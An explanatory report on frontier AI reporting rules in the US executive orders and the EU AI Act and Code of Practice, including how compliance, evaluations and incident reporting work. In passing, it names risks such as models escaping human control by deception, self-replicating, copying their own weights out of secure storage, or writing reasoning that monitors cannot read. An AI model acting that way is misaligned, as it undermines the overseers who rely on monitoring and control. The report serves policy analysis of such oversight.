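# Government Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Models: Accountability and the Risk of State Overreach

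## What reporting requirements are and what the dispute is about

Reporting requirements for frontier AI oblige the companies building the most capable AI models to tell a government what they are building, how they have tested it and how they protect it. Two sets of rules have shaped the debate. President Joe Biden imposed the American rules on October 30, 2023, through the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), or Executive Order 14110. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked that order on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. The European Union's rules are in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. They have bound developers of newly released models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been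 able to fine those developers since August 2, 2026.

Neither set of rules made a developer wait for official approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The American order told the Secretary of Commerce to require information, reports or records from companies, but it included no approval step. In the EU, many developers follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. They must give officials a safety report by the time the model goes on the market. The Code's text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the full report to arrive up to 15 business days later if officials consider the developer to be acting in good faith and already have an interim version. Much of the dispute is still about approval, because critics of reporting doubt that a duty to inform officials about a model will stay separate for long from a duty to get their permission.

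### What developers know and officials do not

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about virology, though its makers didn't build it for any of these tasks in particular. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) named the makers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini as leading developers that already published some safety information. Those models are no longer at the frontier in late 2026.

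The breadth of these models' abilities also worries governments. The 2023 order gave examples of the dangers: a model that helps non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one that finds and exploits software flaws across many targets, and one that escapes human control by deception. Officials want to know about such abilities before release because some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy the weights, and a later government order cannot recover the copies.

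Over the longer term, reporting can also help governments write better rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, argues that officials who lack information about the industry may regulate the wrong things or write rules that do not work. Kolt and colleagues give the example of the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models, the broad models on which products such as chatbots run.

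The developer, by contrast, knows what data and how much computing power went into a model, what behavior the training rewarded, and what is in training now. It also has the results of its own safety tests and a record of near misses. The Code of Practice shows roughly how far this knowledge goes beyond a published test score. Developers that sign it agree to compare the risks a model poses with safeguards in place to the risks it poses when pushed to show everything it can do. They also agree to provide at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that others can judge whether the company has interpreted the score correctly, and to outline how they intend to develop the model over the next six months.

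Some of the gap concerns new models that companies use internally, including for AI research, before selling them or without ever selling them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies disclose what these models can do, what they do in practice, what safeguards surround them and who in the company is in charge of them. The paper acknowledges that developers may treat any such list as the most they need to disclose. Interest in this kind of disclosure has reached Washington. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October on a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies reveal what part AI plays in building their next models.

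Kolt and colleagues compare AI with two older industries. Aviation regulators may inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products, so that each can form its own view. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, so the case for telling governments more has come partly from inside the industry.

A developer does not know everything about its own model either. According to a recital in the AI Act (one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles), reprinted in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market and in use. A report written before release can therefore convey only what the company has found so far.

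### Training compute

A law about "the most capable models" needs a way to identify them, and both the American and the European rules used training compute. Training a model means feeding it very large amounts of text and other data and, after each batch, adjusting its weights so that its predictions improve slightly. Each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

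Engineers use a rule of thumb for standard models:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens in the training data)

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, training takes roughly six operations per weight, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the EU's threshold of 10^25.

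Compute appeals to lawmakers because a company can estimate it before training a model, since it has to reserve the chips in advance. The model's abilities can't be tested until it exists. The EU counts the compute used for the main training run, and also for later fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, as long as the purpose is to make the model more capable before deployment. It does not count the compute used to answer users afterwards. The European Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes, and has left itself room to change its approach.

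### Four powers

Words such as "oversight" cover at least four different powers, and a government can hold one of them without the rest.

The mildest of these powers is the power to demand information. It creates a reporting duty, which legally requires developers to give officials information but not to wait for their permission. The 2023 American order imposed only this duty on frontier developers. In the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, *Article 91* lets the Commission request a model's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies with the law. The Commission may fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

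Inspection goes further, because officials examine the model themselves and can look for things that nobody at the company thought to measure. Article 92 lets the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, run its own evaluations, appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. It may do so to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models.

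Under Article 93, the Commission may also request that a developer take steps to comply with the law. It may request safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The Act calls these requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine.

The last power is the power to forbid release, which can take two forms. Licensing forbids an activity, such as releasing a model, until officials approve it. Under a case-by-case prohibition, release is lawful without prior approval until an official intervenes. Article 93 gives the Commission the second kind of power, since it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The EU therefore has strong powers over general-purpose models but does not license them.

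The current American arrangement is harder to classify. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Conner (2026) nonetheless describes the arrangement as licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. Whether that description fits depends on what happens to a developer that declines, which the order does not settle.

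### Accountability

Supporters say reporting requirements make developers accountable. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the standard account in political science, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

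Suppose a company finds, a week before launch, that its model gives a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen, and reports this to the AI Office. In Bovens's terms, the company is the actor, the Office is the forum and the report is the explanation. The report by itself only gives the Office information. For accountability, officials must also be able to ask why the company thinks its safeguards are good enough, judge the answer, and expose the company to some consequence if the answer is poor.

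Bovens argues that accountability differs from merely supplying information because a sanction is possible, whether or not anyone imposes it. The sanction need not be a fine, and he counts the ordeal of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. The forum also need not impose the sanction itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to act.

Filing reports with a government or publishing them does not by itself meet this definition. Filed reports do not make a company accountable if nobody who receives them has the skill to question them. Kolt and colleagues therefore ask for technical competence, legal authority, independence and good information security in the officials who receive reports, a combination they say governments still have to develop. Bovens treats transparency as valuable groundwork, but publishing a document does not guarantee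 that any particular forum will scrutinize it. Publication does widen the choice of forums, which on his account can include journalists, courts and parliaments.

### Overreach and discretion

Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping, and to William I of England, who in 1085 required property holders to give him a count of what they owned. In modern usage the relationship has almost reversed, and authorities answer to citizens. Reporting rules for AI follow the older pattern by making companies report to the state, which is why people who don't object to accountability can still be uneasy about them.

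Critics fear overreach, which can take two forms. Officials may act without legal authority, for instance by demanding documents from a company that the law does not cover. They may also use a lawful power for something other than its intended purpose. For example, an agency could properly collect security documents, then threaten further requests to make a developer change how its chatbot talks about the president. Each request might look correct on its own. The AI Act has a safeguard against both forms of overreach in Article 91, which requires every request to state its legal basis and its purpose.

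Discretion is an official's freedom to choose whom a rule covers, what to ask for, or whether to act. It differs from overreach, though the two often appear together in arguments. Every reporting regime contains some discretion, because technology changes faster than statutes. The 2023 order let the Secretary of Commerce define, and regularly revise, the technical conditions that brought a model under the reporting duty. The 2026 order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmarking process. Officials can make lawful choices of this kind for sensible reasons or for bad ones that are hard to detect, and a secret test makes their motives even harder to check.

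Officials can therefore also be actors in Bovens's sense, with courts, legislators and the press as their forums. A reporting regime can hold developers accountable but not officials, or officials but not developers. Developers might report fully to an agency that nobody oversees, or a closely supervised agency might receive reports that contain nothing useful.

### Three views and what divides them

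One view is that reporting makes developers answerable, because it lets people outside the company question its safety claims and gives the company a reason to test carefully. A second view is that reporting gives officials too much discretion. They decide who must report and what to ask, and an agency that knows of every model before launch is well placed to start deciding which ones may launch. A third view is that reports achieve little unless the public and outside auditors can check them, since everyone else must otherwise trust what the company and the agency tell each other in confidence. Kolt and colleagues would send reports on risks and safeguards to independent experts as well as to government, but not to the general public.

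People hold these views partly because of temperament or their general opinion of companies and governments, but they also disagree about three factual questions. The first is what the reports reveal. If officials learn only what a company would have published anyway, the claim that reporting makes developers accountable loses most of its force. The second is whether reporting leads to government control over release. The fear of excessive discretion depends heavily on this, because a duty to send documents is a modest burden if it goes no further. The third is what restrains officials. Statutes, judges and legislators may all do so, provided judges and legislators can find out what the officials are doing. That has been difficult in the United States. The administration finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for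 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it. In mid-October, Conner still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer.

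## What the 2023 US order required and how it was carried out

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages in the Federal Register, and its reporting duty takes up less than one page. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building very capable models and from anyone who owned a very large computing cluster. The legal basis for this requirement was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information. Critics disputed from the start whether the law authorized such a requirement.

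### What developers had to report

The duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, so a company could be covered before it had trained anything. The order defined such a model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the data without human labels. The model must also have at least tens of billions of weights, work in a wide range of contexts, and either perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

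A model meets this definition even if the developer has added safeguards to keep users from its dangerous abilities. This matters because someone who steals the weights could remove the safeguards. Developers can rarely tell in advance whether a planned model will have such abilities, so until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order used training compute as a stand-in, with a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models.

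Companies had to report, on an ongoing basis, any current or planned work to train these models. They also had to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the training process from sophisticated attackers. For example, an intruder might tamper with training data to plant a behavior that the developer never notices.

Companies had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them and what measures protected them. The owner and possessor can differ, for instance when a developer stores its weights on a cloud company's servers.

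Companies also had to report how their finished models performed in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. They had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved the models' test results.

The order tied these test reports to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Commerce Department. But NIST had 270 days to write its guidance and Commerce had only 90 days to start requiring reports. To cover the gap, the order listed four areas in which companies had to include the results of any red-teaming:

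- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate or spread itself.

This interim list is narrower than the order's definition of a dangerous model, which also mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that evade human control through deception. The list is limited to testing "that the company has conducted". A developer that had never tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon had no result to report, and Section 4.2(a) did not expressly require it to run the test.

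### Computing clusters and foreign customers

The duty to report clusters was broader in one respect, because it applied to individuals and any organization as well as companies. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order's initial definition covered machines in a single data center, connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

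A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity, so they take longer. Officials with a list of such clusters would still have known where someone could train a frontier model, whether or not anyone had announced one.

Sections 4.2(c) to (e) told Commerce to propose a separate rule for American cloud providers. A provider would have to report when a foreign person used its machines to train a large model with potential abilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Providers would also have to bar foreign resellers from offering their services unless the resellers passed on the same information. Those resellers would have to verify their foreign customers' identities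 and keep records of names, payment sources and internet addresses, and the providers would have to make sure they did.

Unlike Section 4.2(a), which had companies report on themselves, this plan had cloud companies report on their customers. It also rested on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. In a message to Congress printed as *House Document 118-75*, Biden presented the cloud provisions as a further response to an existing national emergency over cyberattacks. The White House said on January 29, 2024, that Commerce had proposed a draft of the cloud rule, according to a public tracker of the order's implementation kept by researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

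### The January 2024 survey

Commerce carried out Section 4.2(a) through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which had long experience surveying industries that matter to defense. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The date comes from the Federal Register notice of the Bureau's later proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

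Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan that same day at an event held by Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Stanford HAI recorded her as saying that companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data for review. The Bureau of Industry and Security had sent out one survey, which its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later called a pilot, whereas Raimondo's description sounds like a permanent duty covering every large model.

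Outsiders could learn very little about how the requirements were carried out. On January 29 the White House announced that developers now had to report both their most powerful models and their large clusters. Stanford HAI marked the two requirements as "in progress", partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply, and by the end of May its researchers had found no further conclusive evidence. As late as September, lawyers at Mayer Brown were still inferring what the January announcement meant, writing in Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* that it "now appears" to have referred to the survey.

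When the survey arrived, the companies had committed to a set of categories for safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Commerce released guidance on red-teaming six months later, on July 26, 2024, according to a news release carried by Publicnow (2024). One company could have tested for biological risk by watching novices attempt laboratory tasks, and another by giving its model a written quiz, and both could have reported a result under the same heading. Officials would then have had to work out how the two results compared.

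The White House stated in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on the order's first anniversary, that companies had notified the Department of Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The department made a similar statement. Neither statement included findings from the reports.

### The rule proposed in September 2024

On September 9, 2024, the Bureau released a proposed rule that would have turned the one-off survey into a regular duty. A company would first send a short email, and the Bureau would reply with detailed questions.

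The email would be due each quarter, on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. A company would have to send one if it was carrying out a training run above the compute threshold, planned to do so within six months, or was acquiring or building a large cluster. It would then have 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven days to answer any request for clarification.

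A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had no covered activity. After that, it would not have had to report again until it started a new training run or acquired a cluster above the thresholds. These confirmations would have kept the Bureau in touch with developers, which may go a long time between very large training runs.

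The rule would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. The Bureau noted that "company" could include universities and research centers. The rule would not have covered a foreign developer with no American presence, although officials might have learned of such a developer through the cloud plan if it rented American machines.

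Few companies would have had to report. The Federal Register notice estimates that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so the first reports would have mostly covered models still being trained or planned.

The Bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's full-time work. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the rule a procedural measure that required little more than an email or two every few months. That description fits the quarterly notice better than the questionnaire that followed it, but even 333 hours a year is a small burden for a company that can afford such a training run. Bullock nonetheless considered the rule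 important because of how much officials could learn from it (Bullock, 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*).

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to add the new rule to existing regulations on industrial surveys, which supplied the penalties. The regulations let the Bureau subpoena a company that fails to respond, and the government can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Anyone who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for these companies, though the possibility of prison might matter to their executives.

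The same maximum penalties apply to anyone who willfully discloses a company's confidential answers. The Bureau treats all survey responses as confidential, and nobody may publish them unless the Under Secretary for Industry and Security decides that keeping them secret is contrary to the interest of national defense.

The Bureau justified the rule largely by the needs of the defense industry, as one would expect under the Defense Production Act. It argued that the government had to know whether American companies were building enough of these models, whether the models were reliable enough for military products, and how well their makers protected them from attack. It also wanted to know which dangerous abilities an adversary might exploit. The reports were meant to help the industry as well as to monitor it, since they might have led officials to stimulate the development of certain models.

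None of the leading developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting as such. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, some changes to the definitions and secure handling of the data. OpenAI wanted limits on what the Bureau could ask and how it could use the answers.

### Where the rule departed from the order

OpenAI had reason to ask for limits. The Federal Register text of the order lists three kinds of information that developers must provide, on training, weights and red-teaming. According to the Bureau's notice, Section 4.2(a)(i) "mandates" reports on four. The fourth, which does not appear in the order, is "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of these models, or to activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

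The notice lists four items but, a few lines later, refers to developers' "obligations 1–3, above", which suggests that someone added the extra item to a finished list of three. The addition does not look like a clerical slip, because the draft regulation repeats it. The draft includes "other information" among the topics the Bureau's questions must address, and introduces those topics by saying that the questions "may not be limited to" them.

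The order's list would have required an official asking about a developer's foreign investors to connect the question to training, weights or testing. Under the proposed rule, the official could call the investors a national security concern, or ask without tying the question to any listed topic.

The order let Commerce revise which models and clusters were covered, but it gave no similar instruction about the kinds of information companies had to report. The Bureau attributed the additional category to the president, which let it avoid explaining why it wanted that information, and it gave no separate reason in the notice.

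The Bureau has a reasonable defense. It was also relying on Defense Production Act powers that an earlier order, Executive Order 13603, had delegated to Commerce. The Act allows the president to obtain information that "may be necessary or appropriate" to carry it out, so the Bureau may not have needed Executive Order 14110 to ask additional questions. A fixed list would also have become outdated quickly. The order's three subjects do not include, for example, how a company uses an unreleased model inside its own business, which has since become a prominent concern. Bullock described the resulting power as "extremely broad and flexible" and thought that using it would teach officials what to ask. But the Bureau could have made this case openly, as its own proposal, and invited companies to comment.

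The rule also loosened the order's terms on testing. Under the draft regulation, companies would report results from "relevant" red-teaming, but the text doesn't mention NIST's guidance. The four interim areas appear only in the notice's explanation of why the government needs the information. Companies would have had neither an outside reference nor a list in the rule for determining which tests were relevant, and the Bureau would have decided that through its questions.

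The Bureau raised the minimum networking speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower clusters. It also dropped the requirement that all the machines sit in one data center, which would have included clusters spread over several sites.

### No safety standard and no power to stop a release

Section 4.2(a) set no limit on how risky a model could be. Companies had to describe what they had done "to meet safety objectives", but the order did not specify the objectives. NIST had to write guidelines and best practices to encourage the industry to agree on standards. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak in January 2024 that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar". But a company would still have complied with Section 4.2(a) if it had truthfully reported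 that its model gave a novice real help with a biological weapon and then released the model the next day.

The section also did not let officials delay or forbid a release, and it did not use the Defense Production Act's powers to inspect premises and take sworn testimony. When the government tested models before release, it relied on agreements with two developers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release.

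The proposed timetable did not always require developers to provide test results before releasing a model. Suppose a developer planned to start training in May, run its safety tests in late August and release the model on September 1. It would report the plan in its April notice, before there was a model to test. Its answers after the July notice might be due before the tests had finished. The next notice would be due on October 15, with up to 30 days to answer the questions that followed, so the Bureau might not see the results until November. Officials would have known since April that a large model was coming, and could have asked the company about it informally.

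In Bovens's terms, the Bureau was a forum that could question companies but could impose consequences only for failing to answer, not for a bad answer. Confidentiality also kept it from making what it learned public. Any consequences for a bad answer would have had to come from another law, or from officials elsewhere in government who had seen the reports.

### The revocation and the missing results

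Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, in an order that revoked nearly 80 Biden-era actions. The new order's statement of purpose criticizes diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed two White House officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate.

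A second order, this one about AI, followed on January 23. The Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) required the president's advisers to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 for conflicts with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind conflicting actions, or propose to do so. Lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, writing in the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), could not tell which existing work had stopped or should stop.

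The proposed reporting rule was still unfinished at that point. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, had listed it as not final in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), using a copy from mid-November. Bullock had predicted that the Bureau would soon adopt an amended version unless the next administration changed course. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the proposal but not the Defense Production Act, which only Congress can repeal. There is no public sign that the Bureau ever adopted the rule, and no clear record that it formally withdrew it. The federal government has since turned to voluntary arrangements, including the June 2026 order on early access to models.

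Neither of the January 2025 orders mentions the survey responses that Commerce already held. The responses were confidential under the Defense Production Act and the Bureau's existing regulations, so revoking Biden's order did not make them public. It is not publicly known whether officials kept using the responses or passed them to other agencies.

No result from the survey appears to have been published either. Confidentiality explains why nobody outside government has seen a company's answers, but it does not fully explain why there is no summary. Earlier surveys under the same power led to long written assessments, and Bullock notes that the Bureau produced one on the AI industry in 1994. But with at most about 15 companies involved, even an average could have revealed what a particular developer reported. The Bureau could more safely have published the number of companies that answered,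 or the number that had tested for each of the four dangers.

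## What the EU AI Act requires of model providers

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their models, have safeguards and security in place, and report incidents. Most of what they tell European officials is therefore about how they have met duties other than reporting. The American order had companies report the safety tests they had run, but it did not expressly require them to run any.

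The Act calls a developer a "provider". Suppose that on January 4, 2027, a provider finalizes its plans for a new general-purpose model and knows that training will take more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The provider has signed the Code of Practice and wants to release the model in Europe on June 1.

### Notification and documentation

The company's first deadline is January 18. Under Article 52, reprinted by Hannes Snellman, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Companies can usually tell before training is complete whether a model will meet the threshold. In the notification, the company must show that the model meets the threshold, and it may argue that the model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. According to a recital, early notice matters most for open-source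 models because the law is harder to apply after their release.

Officials learn from the notification that a model is coming, but little about what it can do. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the company to keep more detailed technical documentation, covering how it trained and tested the model and the results of the evaluations. The company does not routinely send this documentation to anyone. The AI Office can request it, either for its own use or on behalf of national authorities that need it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The minimum contents depend on the model's size and risk, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*.

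Article 53 also requires the company to give technical information to businesses that build products on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

### The safety duties

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) imposes four further duties only on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and the machines that hold it from attack.

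The Act sets no deadline for developers to hand over their test results. As written, Articles 52 to 55 require developers to send officials the notification and any incident reports automatically, but to provide the documentation only on request. The report that officials receive when a model is released comes from the Code of Practice, which sets its timing and contents and which companies may decline to sign.

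### The safety framework

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the Act's safety duties into ten commitments. The first is to adopt a framework, a standing set of rules for how the company assesses risks and decides whether to go ahead with a model. The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days after approval.

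The framework sorts each major risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. For cyberattacks, a company might put a model that speeds up a skilled attacker in one tier, and a model that breaks into well-defended networks by itself in the next. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The company must also outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

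Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a long list of examples that includes threats to privacy and democratic processes.

A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must allow a safety margin, for instance in case its tests missed some of the model's capabilities. If the risks are too high, it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. A company that found its model gave novices real help with a biological weapon could therefore release it only if it could justify treating the risk as acceptable. The American order would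 have allowed the company to report the finding and release the model the next day. The weakness of the Code is that each company defines "acceptable" itself. It must explain its criteria to the AI Office, but the Code contains no common numerical limit.

The security commitment sets a more specific minimum. A company must plan for attacks by insiders and by outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. It must also consider "other expected threat actors", which leaves the company to judge whether to prepare for a foreign intelligence service. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

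### The Model Report

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, June 1 in this example. In its central part, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to proceed. It must also say whether outsiders, including governments, influenced the decision.

To support this argument, the company must report all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, how it ran and scored each test and, where possible, how people performed on it. It must also supply five samples of inputs and outputs per test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The report must describe every safety measure and its limits. Measures can interfere with one another. For instance, training a model on examples of bad behavior may make later bad behavior harder to spot.

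Other parts of the report describe the model itself. The company must provide the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything), the principles it wants the model to follow, and the topics it wants the model to refuse. It must also say how it uses the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, which gives officials some view of what happens inside the company.

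Officials also get information that competitors would value. A signatory must tell them about developments that materially change the risks, such as a new way to improve models' abilities or a more efficient design. It must also report if people can no longer easily read the reasoning a model writes before answering, because some safeguards depend on monitoring that text. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what the company submits.

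A signatory may redact the copy it gives the AI Office only where national security law requires it. If a US agency tested whether an American company's model could help build nuclear weapons and classified the results, the company might have to leave out some of the most important evidence.

If the AI Office accepts a delay of 15 business days, the company may submit its full report as late as June 22. Until then, it has to provide only an interim report with its justification for proceeding and any developments that change the risks. The interim report can omit the full test results and the description of safeguards, so the public could be using the model for three weeks before officials see most of the evidence for the company's justification.

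The AI Office does not approve the report, and the company need not wait for a reply. For example, the Code lets a signatory skip some commitments for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The earlier model can qualify if the company has completed its own assessment and the AI Office has "received" the Model Report. The company must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but the AI Office need not have found the report sound.

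After release, the company must update the report if something seriously undermines the justification it gives. If the company plans a change that would do this, such as giving the model powerful new tools, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or its safety is similar to that of a reference model.

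Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Outside evaluators

The Code gives independent evaluators a role both before and after release. The Model Report must include any available reports from outside evaluators who took part in the company's assessment, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why the company chose them. A company that used no outside evaluator must show that it met one of the Code's conditions for not using one. An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the company financially or operationally and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control.

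Once the model is on the market, the company must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access, unless the model is similarly safe to a reference model. The evaluators get the most capable version on sale, the reasoning the model writes out, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards is especially useful because it lets evaluators see what someone could do with the model after bypassing its protections.

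Under the Code of Practice, companies choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly, and their disclosure policies may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The Code does not say how many evaluators are adequate, so a company could comply under a lenient reading with very few.

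### Serious incidents

The Code turns the Act's phrase "without undue delay" into a set of deadlines. They run from the day the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
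| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The breach category also includes a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. The first report describes the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. A root-cause analysis can follow. The company reports again at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

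Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. A company may have to update its Model Report after one, and officials may learn of it as part of a pattern connected with a real incident. A model's failed attempt to copy itself might therefore go unreported for some time.

### Who signed and what signing changes

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller, and the safety chapter is relevant only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk. The list does not include the leading Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

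xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It has to show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code went far beyond the Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*.

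A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It must test its models, reduce their risks, report incidents and show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, but it does not have to follow the Code's timetable. Whether Meta must give officials anything like a Model Report on the day of release depends on what the Commission accepts as adequate.

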